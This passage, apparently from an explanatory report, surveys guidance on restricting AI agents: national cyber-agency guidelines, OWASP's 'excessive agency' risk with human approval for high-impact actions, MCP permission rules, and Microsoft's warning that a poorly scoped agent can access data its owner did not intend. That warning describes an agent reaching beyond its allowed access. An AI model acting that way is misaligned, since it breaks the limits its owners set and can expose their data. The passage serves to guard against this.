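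National cyber agencies, including those of Britain and the United States, published joint, non-binding guidelines on secure AI development in 2023. They advise developers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "excessive agency" among the main risks of applications built on language models. Its guidance, which is also non-binding, recommends human approval for high-impact actions.

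MCP requires servers to recognise that a broad permission can include narrower ones, but only recommends starting with minimal permissions. A server that doesn't meet the requirement violates the standard, but that alone isn't illegal. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and a least-privilege role can access data its owner didn't intend it to. This is a vendor's advice, but a customer can make it binding on a supplier by putting it in a contract.
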